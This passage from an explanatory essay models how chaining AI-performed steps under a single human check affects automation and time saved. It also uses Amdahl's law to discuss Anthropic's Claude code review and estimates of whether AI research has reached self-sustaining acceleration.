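| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

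Taken separately, steps 1 and 2 are quicker by hand, and only step 3 is worth giving to AI. The person then spends 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and she checks only the final result, she spends 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. AI does step 2 even though it usually fails at it, because having the person do that step would break the chain and add back the 25 minutes for step 1.

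This depends on a very good final check. The chain succeeds in only 26% of attempts, so if she accepted one in ten of the bad results, about 22% of the results she accepted would be wrong. The model assumes that she catches every failure and that a longer chain takes no longer to check. Demirer, Horton and colleagues note that chains would still save time if each extra step added less checking time than the step would take on its own.

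The order of the steps also affects how much of a job is automated. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the cheapest arrangement uses no AI, but if the two that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both with one check and the automation rate rises from 0% to 50%.

Their evidence from real work fits the theory. They combined data on what people use Claude for with descriptions of business processes, and found that AI does neighbouring steps together more often than would happen by chance. When similar steps appear in different processes, AI is also more likely to do the ones whose surrounding steps it does. The evidence for whole occupations is less direct because a language model had to work out the order of the tasks, although its orderings matched human ones fairly well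 where the researchers could compare them.

### Small improvements and sudden jumps

Chains of steps can make automation advance in jumps even when AI improves smoothly. In an example also from Demirer, Horton and colleagues, a hard step takes a person 6 minutes by hand, and the easy step after it takes 8 minutes by hand or 4 minutes to request from AI and check. AI's chance of success on the hard step is its chance on the easy step raised to the eleventh power. The person's time in the table is calculated from their formula.

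| AI's success on the easy step | AI's success on the hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Person's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Almost 0% | The person does both | 14 minutes |
| 60% | 0.4% | AI does the easy step | 12.7 minutes |
| 80% | 9% | AI does the easy step | 11 minutes |
| 90% | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 minutes |
| 95% | 57% | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 minutes |
| 99% | 90% | AI does both, with one check | 4.5 minutes |

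Going from 60% to 90% on the easy step saves the person about two minutes, and she still does the hard step herself. Going from 90% to 99% saves her almost six minutes. Someone who saw only the first improvement would probably conclude that better AI makes little difference to this job.

Gans and Goldfarb also expect jumps, but for a different reason. Automating one task changes how much a company gains from automating another, so the company may profit from adopting several tools together even if it wouldn't profit from adopting just one.

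In the chain model, though, neither jump removes the last person. Every chain ends in a human check by assumption, so even a perfect AI would leave the person with 4 minutes of work. We can use the model to understand how one check can replace a lot of human work, but not to predict when nobody will need to make that check.

### Why people may not keep the last tasks

Amdahl's law allows *f* to change. When human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, the company had Claude review every proposed change before it was merged into the shared code. Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Claude's reviews can't yet replace other checks, because they would have missed the other two thirds, but the existing process had missed all of these bugs.

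Anthropic also says its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate without corrections rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded, and the kinds of tasks people gave it may have changed. Even so, a rise of this size suggests that at least some of the human work in these sessions was temporary.

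Some tasks can disappear without AI learning to do them. In the long-run version of the chain model, companies can reorganize jobs as well as hand steps to AI. Passing work between people takes time because the first person has to explain what she did and why. Suppose one employee at the bicycle shop compares suppliers' prices and writes a memo for another, who places the order. If one agent compares the prices and places the order, nobody needs the memo. The owner could also make a check unnecessary by limiting the damage a mistake can do, for example by letting an agent change prices only within 5% and undoing any change that loses sales.

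Automating the last tasks may also bring the largest gains. By Amdahl's law, raising *f* from 80% to 90% lifts the limit on the speedup from 5 to 10, while raising *f* from 90% to 99% lifts the limit from 10 to 100. In the model by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, a tool that improves a late stage adds more to the final product than one that improves an early stage by the same factor, because its gain passes through fewer later stages. If people are the bottleneck now, removing it would have a large effect, so the modest 30% rise in releases is poor evidence that AI's effect will stay modest.

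This would happen more suddenly if the remaining tasks were alike. Suppose the human task in each of the company's twenty jobs is to check a finished document. An AI that could do this reliably would raise the automation rate only from 90% to 100%, but the number of fully automated jobs from zero to twenty. If one job instead depends on knowing a difficult supplier and another on remembering what regular customers like, the jobs would probably be fully automated one at a time.

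A general improvement in language models' ability to check work wouldn't give them the local knowledge that a good check often requires, such as the cycling club's returned order in the owner's report. This makes a sudden change less likely, even though nearly every job involves checking.

### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

The remaining human tasks matter especially in AI research, because better AI can do more of the research that produces the next AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback would be strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps accelerating even if companies stop adding researchers and computing power.

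Their condition multiplies three quantities:

*r* × *e* × *k* > 1

Here *r* is the percentage by which AI methods become more efficient for each 1% more research effort. A more efficient method reaches the same ability with less computing. The term *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and *k* measures how strongly the index responds to more efficient methods. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at about 1 and *k* at about 6.5, so *e* has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

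If methods become 1% more efficient and *k* is 6.5, the index rises by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15.4% to research effort, effort rises by 1%, which makes methods another 1% more efficient, and the cycle repeats. If each point adds only 9%, effort rises by about 0.6%, and each round of gains is smaller than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI didn't clearly make engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the staff's answer is very likely too high, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold.

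Their conclusion that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable but far from certain. The 9% gain per point is an average, and they expect each point to have a larger effect than the one before. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that methods become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. If methods instead became ten times as efficient each year, the highest estimate they list, the threshold would fall to about 7%. But research effort may be growing much faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

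Replacing every researcher wouldn't guarantee an acceleration either. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. Cunningham and colleagues think it might not, because new ideas may become harder to find, or agents may have to wait for computing power to test them.

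AI may also speed up only part of the work, which could produce a short spurt of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use the same amount of compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. The total falls by almost half, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other process too. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of hours.

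A short burst of progress and a self-sustaining acceleration could look much the same to outsiders. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. Companies also learn from each other, so feedback could become self-amplifying across the whole field even if it would not within any single company alone.

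Cunningham and colleagues' condition for AI research to speed itself up holds the number of people fixed, but that number doesn't have to be zero. Research could therefore accelerate while people still choose the experiments. It could also run without people and slow down.
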